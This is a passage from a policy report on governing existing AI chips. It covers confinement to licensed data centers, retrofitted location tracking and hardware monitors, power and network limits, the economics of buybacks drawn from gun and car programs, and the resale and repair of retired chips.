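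A government could license the hospital's own server room instead. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sites sensitive for national security. Negotiators could extend this to sites that hold medical records. They would have to keep such exceptions rare, because each one adds a small site for inspectors to watch.

### Cloud access instead of ownership

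Barnett proposes a milder policy, in which governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead. Nobody would have to move or give up chips they already own. The number of small clusters would shrink as owners retired old servers and rented cloud capacity instead of replacing them. This would take many years, so the policy suits a government that wants to keep the option of an international limit, not one that needs a limit soon.

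For small owners, the cost depends on how much they use their chips. Renting 64 H100s all year at $2.10 an hour would cost about $1.2 million, compared with $327,000 to keep the university's own chips in a rented space. Renting by the hour would be cheaper if the university needed the chips less than about 28% of the time. Many laboratories have busy and quiet months and might be happy to switch, but a university that runs its cluster day and night would pay much more.

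Renting computing power would also make researchers more dependent on a few companies. Any of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI computing power could raise prices or refuse a customer. Confining chips to approved data centers would create less dependence, because owners could move their servers from one data center to another, but with 1% of space vacant, they may have few alternatives. Governments could reduce the problem by approving university consortia and public computing centers as hosts.

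### How much oversight is worth the loss of control?

The answer depends on the government's goal. If it wants to oversee large training runs, it can get most of the benefit by licensing large sites. At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator concerned with runs of that size could leave smaller clusters alone. Confinement would help with export control because a host would notice if an owner tried to remove a server, but random checks of registered chips would catch many of the same violations for much less money. Of the three goals, only an international limit might justify moving small clusters.

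The limit would also restrict what owners could do with their chips after the move. The university's 64 H100s would reach 10²² operations in less than two days. Any longer run on the full cluster would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. The inspectors would have access to the code and data, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology, but a computer scientist testing a new training method would probably not get one.

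Consolidated chips are also easier to shut down. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other states could act quickly if a government broke the agreement. The notes to another version of the treaty, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, also mention destroying the chips. An owner could lose its servers because its government broke the agreement, even if the owner had no part in the violation.

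Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse centralized chips and monitoring. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This argument should persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't justify moving a hospital's servers to enforce export rules. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries, would help prevent abuse by a single government but would do less to protect a small chip owner in a dispute with the only approved data center operator nearby.

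Confinement might not have to be permanent. Scher and colleagues consider it the only feasible option for now, other than destroying the chips, because inspectors can't rely on their existing security features. They think engineers might develop good enough controls in two to five years, so a law could let owners move their servers back to their own premises once those controls were in place.

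## Can controls be added to chips already sold?

Engineers can add some controls to chips already sold, but the ones they could add soonest are also the easiest to evade. A manufacturer could issue an update that makes chips report their location, or technicians could seal a monitoring device into each server. Inspectors could also measure the electricity and network traffic going into the server room without modifying the chips. Any of these would let owners keep their chips where they are and avoid the cost of confinement.

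The trust ratings in the table are judgments, as are the times given in months.

| | Location software or firmware | Sealed device in the server | Power meters and network limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip generations | Hopper and newer, with signed proof only from Blackwell on | Any, in principle | Any |
| Who must cooperate | Chipmaker and owner | Owner, server maker and, under a treaty, rival states | Data center operator |
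| What it can show | Which chips report, and roughly where they are | Location, links to other chips and possibly the work itself | A ceiling on computation, and whether chips can join a larger run |
| Trust against an ordinary firm | Fair, if refusing is costly | Good | Fair to good |
| Trust against a state | Poor | Unproven | Poor without inspectors on site |
| Development time | Months | Two years or more, then installation | Months for meters and limits, unknown for recognizing hidden training |

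### Software that reports a chip's location

A company can add basic tracking quickly. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing a tool called Fleet Intelligence, and released it to all customers the following May. Nvidia runs attestation checks, which use reports signed by the chip, daily or on demand, but still only for Blackwell and newer chips, not for Hopper chips such as the H100. The H100 can sign similar reports in a protected mode called confidential computing, so Nvidia may be able to support it better partly by writing more software.

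The tool gives only an approximate location. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services, according to The Standard. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. The tool could therefore show that a server had moved from Singapore to China, but not that it had moved from a licensed data center to a warehouse across town.

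An owner with administrator rights can remove the tool with one command, as Nvidia's *RPM Installation* explains. The tool only reads data, so Nvidia can't use it to shut down a smuggled chip. Firmware would be harder to remove because it runs on the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that chips already have the communication hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to issue an update. Transformer cites research suggesting that the rollout might cost less than $1 million, or under 25 cents for each of the 4.3 million Hoppers sold. That estimate excludes the cost of acting on the results. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends combining timed messages with physical inspections, and calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

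Owners can also decline a firmware update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security patches, and would require tracking from the first day on any chip that receives a patch. A cloud company that rents servers to strangers can't safely skip those patches for long, but the owner of an isolated cluster could run old firmware for years. Scher and colleagues rate firmware tracking as somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and don't list it as useful for larger ones.

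Nvidia may get more companies to accept tracking by making it a condition of doing business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to become official partners. A sales executive at one server company told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs. But Nvidia has not announced when its requirement for foreign neoclouds will start, and Fleet Intelligence so far covers at most 1% of the AI chips in use.

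A state might defeat any of these checks by extracting the chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests. If it works at scale, it might also help with older chips whose keys are poorly protected.

Updates could also make chips report more than their location. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and data sent to other chips, which a regulator could use to check a developer's figures. Using these counters would be the cheapest way to meter existing chips, but they are meant for debugging, and a skilled owner could probably falsify the readings. Ansari recommends them only for domestic rules and cooperative providers.

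### Sealing a monitor into the server

A stronger retrofit would place a separate processor between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. Researchers call one such design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The added processor could control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, or save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the work the owner declared. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the AI chip from tampering, if necessary by destroying the chip.

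Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate assumed strong political support, which has not appeared. In April 2026, Ansari still classified on-chip metering, including FlexHEG designs, as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. Nobody has published figures on how much the added processor would slow the AI chip.

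The design doesn't depend on the AI chip's own security, so it could in principle work with an A100. Engineers would probably need a different version for each type of server and the manufacturer's help to connect it. Scher and Thiergart also mention a simpler device, a second processor that only proves its location. Technicians would have to attach it securely, because otherwise an owner could leave the device in Singapore and send the chips to China.

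Repairs would make it difficult to keep servers sealed, since about a third of eight-chip servers might need opening each year. If an enclosure destroyed its contents when opened, a routine repair could destroy eight chips. A seal that only shows tampering would be more practical, because an inspector could break it, watch the repair and fit a new one. Ansari argues that hardware controls should generally be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections are, rather than to be impossible to defeat. Cooling also makes sealing harder, since an air-cooled H100 server gives off up to 10 kilowatts of heat and needs large openings that an attacker could use.

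An ordinary company would probably find a well-made enclosure too difficult and risky to attack. It is unknown whether one could withstand a state, and protection against well-resourced attackers is among the problems that O'Gara and colleagues say need more research. Rival governments would also have to trust that the device contained no hidden way in. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two outputs differed. The blocs could even put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie would still have inspectors check random devices for tampering and require owners to explain any period when a chip was off.

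### Measuring from outside the chip

Power meters and network limits work on chips of any age because they don't require changes to the chip. The operator has to let inspectors install the equipment and check that no cable bypasses it.

A cluster's electricity use can be used to calculate the most computing it could have done. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ operations. H100 servers would use about 180 megawatt-hours to perform that many, even at their full rated 8-bit speed, which no real training run reaches. A site with H100s that used 100 megawatt-hours in a year therefore can't have exceeded the limit in that year. But 64 H100s could use about 700 megawatt-hours in a busy year, and the meter wouldn't show whether they had trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

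Software can sometimes distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, based on power, network traffic and readings from inside the servers. The tests used cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. An accuracy of 95% may also be too low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 monitored clusters are training secretly, and the software misclassifies 5% of the clusters in each group. It would correctly flag nine or ten clusters and wrongly flag about 50. Scher and Thiergart expect that recognizing training from power use would be difficult if a state were trying to hide it, though temporary access to the owner's code would help.

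They are more hopeful about limiting network traffic. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but give the group only a very slow connection to anything else. If the group wrote 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, it would use only 3% of a connection that carries 100 megabits per second. Training a model with 70 billion parameters together with another group could mean sending about 140 gigabytes of updates at every step, which would take more than three hours over the same connection. Training normally involves many thousands of steps, so the run would take years.

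Better training methods could weaken this control. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, the average delay would fall to less than a quarter of a second per step. Inspectors could respond by slowing the connection, but only about thirtyfold before it interfered with the text.

Each group could also train a model by itself. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only three months to reach 10²⁴. Network limits are therefore useful for preventing frontier training runs, but a treaty as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues would need much smaller groups or another way to check what the groups compute. Scher and Thiergart think the limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, so development might take only months.

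### Recall, refusal and the need for a registry

Aarne and Petrie hope that governments could recall some existing chips after a census and fit them with FlexHEG controls. They consider a recall of consumer graphics cards impractical, but a recall of data center chips might be affordable. As an example, they discuss security hardware that adds 5–10% to the cost of a chip, or $1,500–3,000 for a $30,000 H100. Two weeks out of service would cost another $700 at the December 2025 rental price, for a total of $2,200–3,700. That is less than the $3,900 a year it might cost to keep the chip in an approved data center, although retrofitting would probably cost more than building the same hardware into a new chip.

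Time is a bigger obstacle. The Hoppers sold so far would fill about 540,000 eight-chip servers. If a crew could retrofit four servers a day, or 1,000 a year, about 540 crews could retrofit them all in a year. If development took two years before that, an H100 bought in 2023 would be about six years old when the work was finished. If its price fell 30% a year, it would then be worth about $3,500, roughly the cost of the retrofit. A recall therefore makes more sense for Blackwell chips, while a government might do better to buy the oldest chips.

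Scher and colleagues are less confident in retrofits, because owners can refuse updates and inspectors must first know where the chips are. A recall has the same weaknesses. An owner who ignored a registration deadline has even more reason to ignore a recall notice, since complying would mean giving up a server for two weeks and getting it back with a monitor inside. Registered drone owners almost never bought add-on transmitters, even though these were much less intrusive.

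Both proposals begin by finding the chips, but they differ on how many can stay outside the controls. Aarne and Petrie accept that a census would miss some chips, because they expect the most powerful models would still be under control. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development at a level that a small hidden cluster could eventually exceed, so they use firmware tracking only to supplement inspections. Aarne and Petrie's standard seems good enough for overseeing frontier developers, but it is not strict enough for the draft treaty.

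Some retrofits can start without a registry. Nvidia already knows many of its customers, and inspectors could fit network limits in large data centers whose addresses are public. But most retrofits need a record of which chips exist and where they belong:

- A location check shows where a chip is, not where it should be. CSET recommends making one organization responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. It would have an independent body run the servers that do the checking, to avoid conflicts of interest.
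- If a chip stops reporting, it may have broken, lost its connection or gone to a smuggler. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 14 of every 100,000 chips would break each day, and officials would need each chip's owner and repair history to decide which silences to investigate.
- A hardware fingerprint is useful only if someone recorded it while the chip was in known hands.
- Inspectors can't convert electricity use into operations without knowing whether the chips are A100s, H100s or something newer.

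IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise concludes that timed location checks would be more effective with a central registry. A retrofit program that relied on the registry would miss any unregistered chips. In the middle compliance scenario, about 0.9 million H100-equivalents outside China would have no controls even if technicians retrofitted every registered chip.

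## Would paying owners to surrender or exchange chips work?

Payment would probably help a government collect small clusters that it had already outlawed. A voluntary buyback would achieve much less, because old chips are scarce now and the owners most willing to sell would have the least useful ones. Buying a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion at recent prices, and many of those chips might have gone out of use anyway. No government has tried this with AI chips, so the evidence comes from programs for guns, cars and refrigerators.

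### Four ways to pay

In a cash purchase, the government buys the chip and can then destroy, store or run it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips and put them in monitored facilities. Keeping the chips running costs much less than destroying them, because the government can rent them out or give researchers time on them. A white paper by Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) considers a similar purchase for a different purpose, supplying GPUs for a US public cloud.

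The main difficulty is finding space to house the chips. A million H100s in standard servers draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than three times the vacant capacity in North America's data centers. A government buying that many would have to leave most of them where they are and license the buildings.

Owners could also keep their chips and accept a subsidy for housing them at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues suggest cheap electricity. But even free electricity would be worth about $1,200 a year per H100 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the $3,900 that hosting might add to a small owner's annual costs. The offer is better for owners whose buildings already qualify for a license, because they don't have to move their chips.

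Scher and colleagues propose that the government buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that officials can certify their destruction and nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored site. If 5% of a million chips failed each year and the government paid $1,000 for each, it would spend only $50 million a year. A price of $1,000 would also be far too low to tempt anyone to break a working chip.

A trade-in gives the owner credit toward a chip with built-in controls. It suits owners who need to keep computing, but it helps only if the controls are effective. Owners can remove Nvidia's tracking tool, and no chip on sale has stronger controls, so a trade-in program today would mostly replace old chips with faster ones that are almost as hard to govern.

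### When would an owner sell?

Suppose the government offers a payment *B* for a chip. The owner could sell it to someone else for *R*, or keep it and earn *E* over its remaining life, after running costs. If keeping the chip is illegal, the owner also faces a penalty *F* with probability *q*. An owner who cares only about money will surrender the chip if

*B* > max(*R*, *E* − *qF*)

In a voluntary scheme *q* is zero, so the government has to offer more than either the market price or the chip's future earnings. A ban reduces the payment needed because it penalizes keeping the chip and lowers *R* by closing the legal market.

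A chip's expected earnings can change quickly. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). A neocloud that rented out a chip at that price for 80% of the year would take in about $23,000 and pay about $5,100 for space and electricity. If rents then fell 30% a year, the chip would earn about $35,000 over three years, after space and electricity but before staff costs. It would earn about $17,000 if rents started at $2.10 an hour, the December 2025 price that Princeton CITP cited as a sign of weak demand for old chips.

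Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* gives an illustrative price of $25,860 for an H100. The neocloud should have accepted a government offer at that price in December but refused it by September. A ban could still have made selling worthwhile in September if the expected penalty was more than about $9,000 per chip, which would require a fine of about $90,000 per chip if the chance of getting caught was 10%.

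Owners who use their own chips can compare the offer with the cost of renting. At the September price, renting a replacement for an H100 that runs day and night would cost almost $29,000 a year. For one that runs a tenth of the time, it would cost less than $3,000. A buyback would therefore attract idle chips first. Collecting them would still have some value, because someone could later put them to use.

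### How a government could waste its money

An owner who is about to scrap a chip will accept almost any price for it, but the government gains nothing by paying. If the owner would otherwise have sold the chip to another user, the buyback removes a chip that would have kept running. Officials therefore need to know what would have happened to the chip without the buyback, which is harder to find out than whether its owner had finished using it.

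A single price per H100-equivalent would also attract the least useful chips. At $25,860, an A100 would earn its owner about $8,150. Stoa puts the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at $9,490, so its owner would do better to sell elsewhere. But the 40-gigabyte version has the same rated speed, and Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished ones at about $7,800 and a report of used ones on eBay for $2,000–4,000. The government would therefore get many 40-gigabyte cards, which are worse for large models. To avoid this, it would need to set a separate price for each model and condition, and test that each chip works.

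A large buyback would also raise the price of used chips. The number for sale is unknown, but the market is young. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported on a new marketplace only in July. Chinese black-market prices suggest how sharply old chips can rise in price during a shortage. Five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). A permanent buyback would also make new chips a safer investment, because buyers would know that the government would buy them later.

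Sellers could spend the money on better chips. A company that sold 64 H100s at Stoa's price would get $1.66 million, enough for 37 B200s at $43,860 each. Those have the rated speed of about 84 H100s, so the company would have nearly a third more computing power than before. The government could prevent this by paying only owners who agreed to register any replacements or buy chips with built-in controls, but it would need a registry to check that they complied.

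### What other buybacks achieved

| Scheme | Did owners have to give up the item? | Number of items | Known effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns, Australia, 1996–97 | Yes | About 640,000 surrendered | Gun deaths fell, but researchers dispute the cause |
| Guns, New Zealand, 2019 | Yes, or modify it or get a special permit | 61,332 surrendered or modified | Unknown |
| Guns, Canada, 2024–26 | Yes, but payment was optional | Over 142,000 declared, collected or destroyed | Too early to tell |
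| Cars, United States, 2009 | No | Nearly 700,000 traded in | Extra sales mostly reversed within seven months |
| Appliances, Mexico, 2009–12 | No | 1.9 million households took part | Much smaller energy savings than forecast |

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a mass shooting in 1996, and paid owners just over A$300 million for them. Gun deaths had already been falling and fell faster afterward, but researchers still disagree about how much the buyback contributed. The evidence is stronger for suicides than for murders. Australians kept buying guns that remained legal, and within about two decades the country had roughly as many guns as before. Removing the most dangerous types may still have helped, but the number of guns surrendered doesn't show whether it did.

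New Zealand's gun buy-back is the best evidence on the value of records. *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (Office of the Auditor-General, 2020) reports that police estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so the 61,332 that owners handed in or modified could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of them. But police had records of up to 15,037 military-style guns, because owners had needed a special endorsement for them. Two months after the scheme ended, owners had handed in 10,009 of these and officials were processing another 4,211, which left 817, or about 5%, to trace.

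A chip buyback after a census could work more like the collection of those recorded guns. Without a census, officials might never know how well the buyback had worked. A follow-up report, New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, explains that the police had no baseline for measuring compliance and gave up trying to improve their estimate.

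The scheme's pricing is also worth copying. Consultants set base prices for more than 300 types or brands of gun, and owners got 95%, 70% or 25% of the base price depending on the gun's condition. Dealers got only what they had paid for their stock. Police expected the payments to total about NZ$120 million, within the NZ$150 million budget, but the cost of running the scheme rose from an estimated NZ$18 million to as much as NZ$35 million. A contractor's unauthorized software change also let a dealer see gun owners' details, and chip owners would worry about a similar breach.

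Canada's gun buyback had more mixed results. The ban began in May 2020, but individual owners could not apply for payment until January 2026. If chip prices fell 30% a year, a chip would lose almost nine-tenths of its value over a delay that long. The government had set aside money for 136,000 guns from individuals, according to paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026), but owners declared about half that many. Businesses claimed payment for another 74,073, according to Windsor News' *Firearms buyback nears its end* (2026). The stronger response from businesses is encouraging for a chip buyback, since most chip owners are also businesses. But gun shops could no longer sell the banned guns in Canada, while a neocloud can still earn money from its chips.

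Canadian gun owners also had reason to doubt that they would be paid for complying or penalized for refusing. The Government of Canada's *Firearms Buyback Program* made payment depend on available funds, although its *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) later promised payment to everyone whose declared guns passed validation. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear a challenge to the ban. Owners now have until 90 days after the ruling to comply, and the court should rule no later than next year, according to Bronskill's *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026). Anyone who expects the court to overturn the ban has little reason to give up a gun now. A legal challenge to a compulsory chip buyback could likewise lead owners to hold on to their chips.

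The US car scheme, known as "Cash for Clunkers", gave buyers $3,500 to $4,500 toward a more efficient car if they traded in an old one. Dealers destroyed the old engines. The vouchers cost $2.85 billion, according to Brookings (2013). *Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra and Puller) compared buyers whose old cars just qualified with those whose cars just missed out. It found that nearly 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a car during the scheme's two months anyway, and that the other subsidized households would have bought one within eight months. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2010) estimated that the scheme led to 360,000 extra sales in July and August, almost all of which would otherwise have happened in the months that followed.

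The government therefore paid roughly $8,000 to $10,000 for each extra sale. But even when a household would have bought a new car anyway, scrapping its old one often kept that car from being sold to another driver. Chip trade-in credits would similarly be a wasteful way to sell new chips, but they could still remove old chips that would have gone to another user.

Mexico's government subsidized new refrigerators and air conditioners for households that gave up old ones, which contractors then destroyed. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler compared electricity bills before and after the exchange and found that households with new refrigerators used 8% less electricity, about a quarter of the saving that earlier studies had predicted. Households with new air conditioners used more than before. The new models were often larger or had more features, and people ran their air conditioners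 more. Judson Boomhower and Davis also found that about half the participants would have bought an efficient appliance without a subsidy. A chip trade-in could disappoint in the same way if owners replaced slow chips with fast ones and then used them more.

### What a million H100-equivalents would cost

Suppose a government buys a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with 80% of the computing power in H100s and 20% in A100s. The A100 share requires 634,000 chips, because each A100 has less than a third of an H100's rated speed. The budget below uses Stoa's prices plus a 15% premium to persuade owners to sell. The administrative cost per chip is what New Zealand spent per gun, converted to US dollars.

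| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 800,000 H100s at $25,860 | $20.7 billion |
| 634,000 A100s at $9,490 | $6.0 billion |
| Premium of 15% | $4.0 billion |
| Administration at $370 per chip | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$31.2 billion** |

The price of the H100s is the biggest uncertainty. Laurent warns that published figures for used GPUs are asking prices, which vary with condition and sales channel. If H100 prices had fallen from $30,000 by the usual 30% a year, three-year-old chips would cost about $10,300 each, and the 800,000 in the budget would cost $8.2 billion. A government that could wait should buy during a glut, perhaps from the liquidators of failed neoclouds, who have to sell.

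The cost per H100-equivalent really removed is higher. Let *c* be the program's cost per H100-equivalent, *a* the share that would have gone out of use anyway, and *r* the share of the payments that owners spend on extra ungoverned chips. If the payment for one H100-equivalent buys *k* new ones, the true cost is

*c* / (1 − *a* − *rk*)

With the premium, the payments average $30,700 per H100-equivalent, which buys about 1.6 H100-equivalents of B200s.

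| Would have gone out of use anyway | No payments spent on ungoverned chips | 10% spent on them | 20% spent on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $31,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 |
| 25% | $42,000 | $53,000 | $72,000 |
| 50% | $62,000 | $92,000 | $172,000 |

If half the chips would have gone out of use anyway, the cost per H100-equivalent removed doubles to about $62,000. If owners also spend a third of their payments on ungoverned chips, the program removes no net computing power. Officials could still truthfully announce that it had destroyed or acquired a million H100-equivalents.

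A buyback also prevents less use if the owner was about to retire the chip. Buying a chip that would otherwise have run for four more years costs the government about $7,800 per year of use prevented. If the owner was going to retire it in eight months, that figure rises to $47,000. Officials could avoid the worst purchases by paying only for chips that had been in regular use for the past year. The US car scheme similarly required owners to have registered and insured their old cars for at least a year.

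### Who should pay?

A government that uses public money can choose the chips that worry it most, including those whose owners don't want new ones. It can also share the cost with whoever benefits. For example, New Zealand's national accident insurer agreed to contribute up to NZ$40 million to the country's gun buyback because it expected fewer injuries. But $31 billion is a lot for taxpayers to pay technology companies, especially for chips that are still profitable.

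Chipmakers could fund trade-ins with credits, but they normally do this to win sales and have less reason to when they can sell everything they make. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. During a shortage, Nvidia could instead offer owners earlier delivery, which would cost it little and might be worth more to them than a discount.

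Trade-in credits could become more attractive if customers struggle to borrow. In *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), SemiAnalysis expects financing to become a major obstacle and describes how Nvidia has guaranteed some neoclouds a minimum income from their GPUs. Nvidia has reportedly paused that program, but it shows how far a chipmaker may go to help customers buy. A trade-in credit could serve as a down payment. A chipmaker would still choose trade-ins that increased its sales, and would have little interest in a university that wanted to keep its A100s.

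A levy on new chips would make the buyers who add to the stock pay for removing part of it. World sales in 2026 will probably be about 25 million H100-equivalents, so a worldwide levy would have to be about $1,250 on each to pay for the buyback in one year. For a B200, that is about $2,800, or 6.5% of its price. Australia financed its gun buyback by raising the national health insurance levy for one year, which spread the cost across taxpayers instead of gun buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump may allow Nvidia to ship hobbled current-gen Blackwell AI GPUs* describes a 2025 proposal to give the US government 15% of the revenue from some chip sales to China.

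A levy would make new chips more expensive, which would encourage owners to keep old ones. Governments could reduce this problem by exempting chips with good built-in controls. For chips not yet sold, a refundable deposit would be better. Buyers would pay it when they bought a chip and get it back when they returned the chip, so the refunds would not require a new tax. A deposit would not encourage the return of chips already in use, because their owners never paid one.

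### Who would refuse any price?

Some owners can't easily sell their chips even if they want the money. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029. To sell those chips, CoreWeave would have to break the contracts or find replacements, and lenders with a claim on the chips might also have to agree. A hospital that has promised to keep scans on site needs computing power in the building, so cash wouldn't help it much, but a trade-in could if the new chips had controls that inspectors trusted.

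Others refuse on principle. *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), a campaign article from a Canadian gun owners' group, urged people who had already declared their guns to pull out of the program. In New Zealand, an opposition politician quoted by Scoop said that most law-abiding owners had handed in their guns but gangs and criminals had not. He had a political reason to say so, but people who want a gun for a crime presumably wouldn't sell it to the police. Few chip owners are likely to object as strongly as gun owners, but anyone collecting chips for a secret project would likewise want to keep them.

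Holders of smuggled chips would sell at the right price, but paying it would reward smuggling and encourage dealers to acquire more chips to sell to the government. New Zealand let unlicensed owners hand in guns without fear of prosecution, but didn't pay them. The same offer for chips would attract few smugglers while buyers in China pay up to $82,000 for an A100 server, or about $10,000 per chip if it has the usual eight. The government could limit the incentive to smuggle by paying only for chips declared before it announced the buyback, but that would exclude most smuggled chips.

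Large AI companies are also unlikely to sell, because they need the computing power and couldn't quickly replace it. Buybacks matter less for these companies, since a government already knows where their data centers are and can license them. When a government is collecting chips on its own territory, Scher and colleagues rate compensation and storage programs as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. They don't list the programs as useful for larger clusters. When one state is checking another, they rate the programs as only somewhat useful at every size. A state hiding a cluster from its rivals has no reason to sell it, but buyback records could help the rivals check its official chip count.

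## What happens to retired chips, and can destruction be proved?

Many AI chips still work when they leave a data center, and their owners usually reuse or sell them, whole or as parts. After that, few public records show where they are. Cloud companies report how many components they reuse, and governments report how many tonnes of old electronics recyclers collect, but neither figure identifies individual chips. To prove that a chip no longer exists, an inspector has to check its identity and watch someone destroy it.

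### Where a server goes

Suppose a cloud company replaces a server that contains eight H100s. It may first move the old server to less demanding work in the same building. A leased server goes back to the leasing company, which will probably rent it out again or sell it. If the cloud company owns the server, it can sell it whole to a dealer, or take it apart, keep some parts as spares and sell the rest. Recyclers shred what nobody else wants and sell the pieces to smelters that recover the copper and gold.

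Companies often shred hard drives to protect customers' data, but an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Owners therefore have little security reason to destroy accelerators and, at recent prices, good reason to sell them.

Amazon sends retired racks to regional hubs, where technicians take them apart. They inspect, repair and test the parts Amazon says it tries hardest to reuse, which include GPUs, and ship the working ones back to data centers. In its review of 2025, Amazon says it also sells retired equipment to third parties, and that robots have begun taking servers apart. Amazon (2024) reported that it had reused, sold or recycled more than 99% of the racks that reached its hubs that year, but not how many it sold. Few of those racks could have held recent AI servers, because the company says it has never retired a server with A100s.

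Google follows the same order of reuse, resale and recycling, according to its *Driving circularity through waste minimization efforts*. It recovered 8.8 million components from retired hardware in 2024, and its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* gives 7.5 million for 2025. It also resold 2.6 million components in 2025, according to Daoud (2026) in *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (IT asset disposition, the business of disposing of old computers). Daoud would like future reports to explain how these components are tracked after they leave Google. A component can be a memory stick or a processor, so the totals don't show how many accelerators Google sold. It may have sold few, because even its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use.

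*Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a website where Microsoft auctions parts it doesn't need to the highest bidder among approved buyers. Some suppliers' contracts forbid Microsoft from reselling certain parts before the warranty support ends, so it stores or recycles them. The description of the auctions doesn't mention accelerators. If Microsoft sold restricted chips this way, keeping them from smugglers would depend largely on how carefully it vetted bidders, since a smuggler with customers in China could often outbid a university.

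### Repairing restricted chips in China

Broken chips can also be repaired and used again. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips by July 2025. Two companies in Shenzhen said they mostly fixed H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them under realistic conditions in a room with space for 256 servers. The other could repair up to 200 a month. They fixed fans, circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts.

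Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but Nvidia can't legally service them there. The repair companies had plenty of customers, although an Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Smuggling is probably widespread, and BNN Bloomberg treats the repair boom as support for that view. But the number of repairs is a poor guide to the number of smuggled chips. The two companies could together repair 8,400 chips a year. That would be enough for only 17,000 to 42,000 chips if each needed a repair every two to five years, as people in the industry told BNN Bloomberg, but enough for 168,000 at the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS assumes. Some of the A100s also reached China legally, before the US ban of 2022.

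The prices matter more for disposal policy. One company charged $1,400–2,800 per repair, while an H100 sold for $45,000–53,000 on the Chinese black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. If a repairer spends *c* on each broken chip, succeeds with a share *p* of them and sells the working ones for *V*, it can pay up to

*pV* − *c*

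for a broken chip. With *V* at $45,000 and *c* at $2,800, this comes to $19,700 if half the repairs succeed, and $1,700 if only a tenth do. A government offering $1,000 for broken H100s could therefore lose many of them to smugglers, unless shipping a chip to China added a lot to the cost. Even a chip that is beyond repair can supply parts for others.

### What e-waste law tracks

Governments regulate old electronics mainly to prevent pollution and recover metals, so they measure them by weight. EU countries report tonnes of e-waste in six categories. One category covers equipment with any side longer than 50 centimetres, which includes both H100 servers and washing machines.

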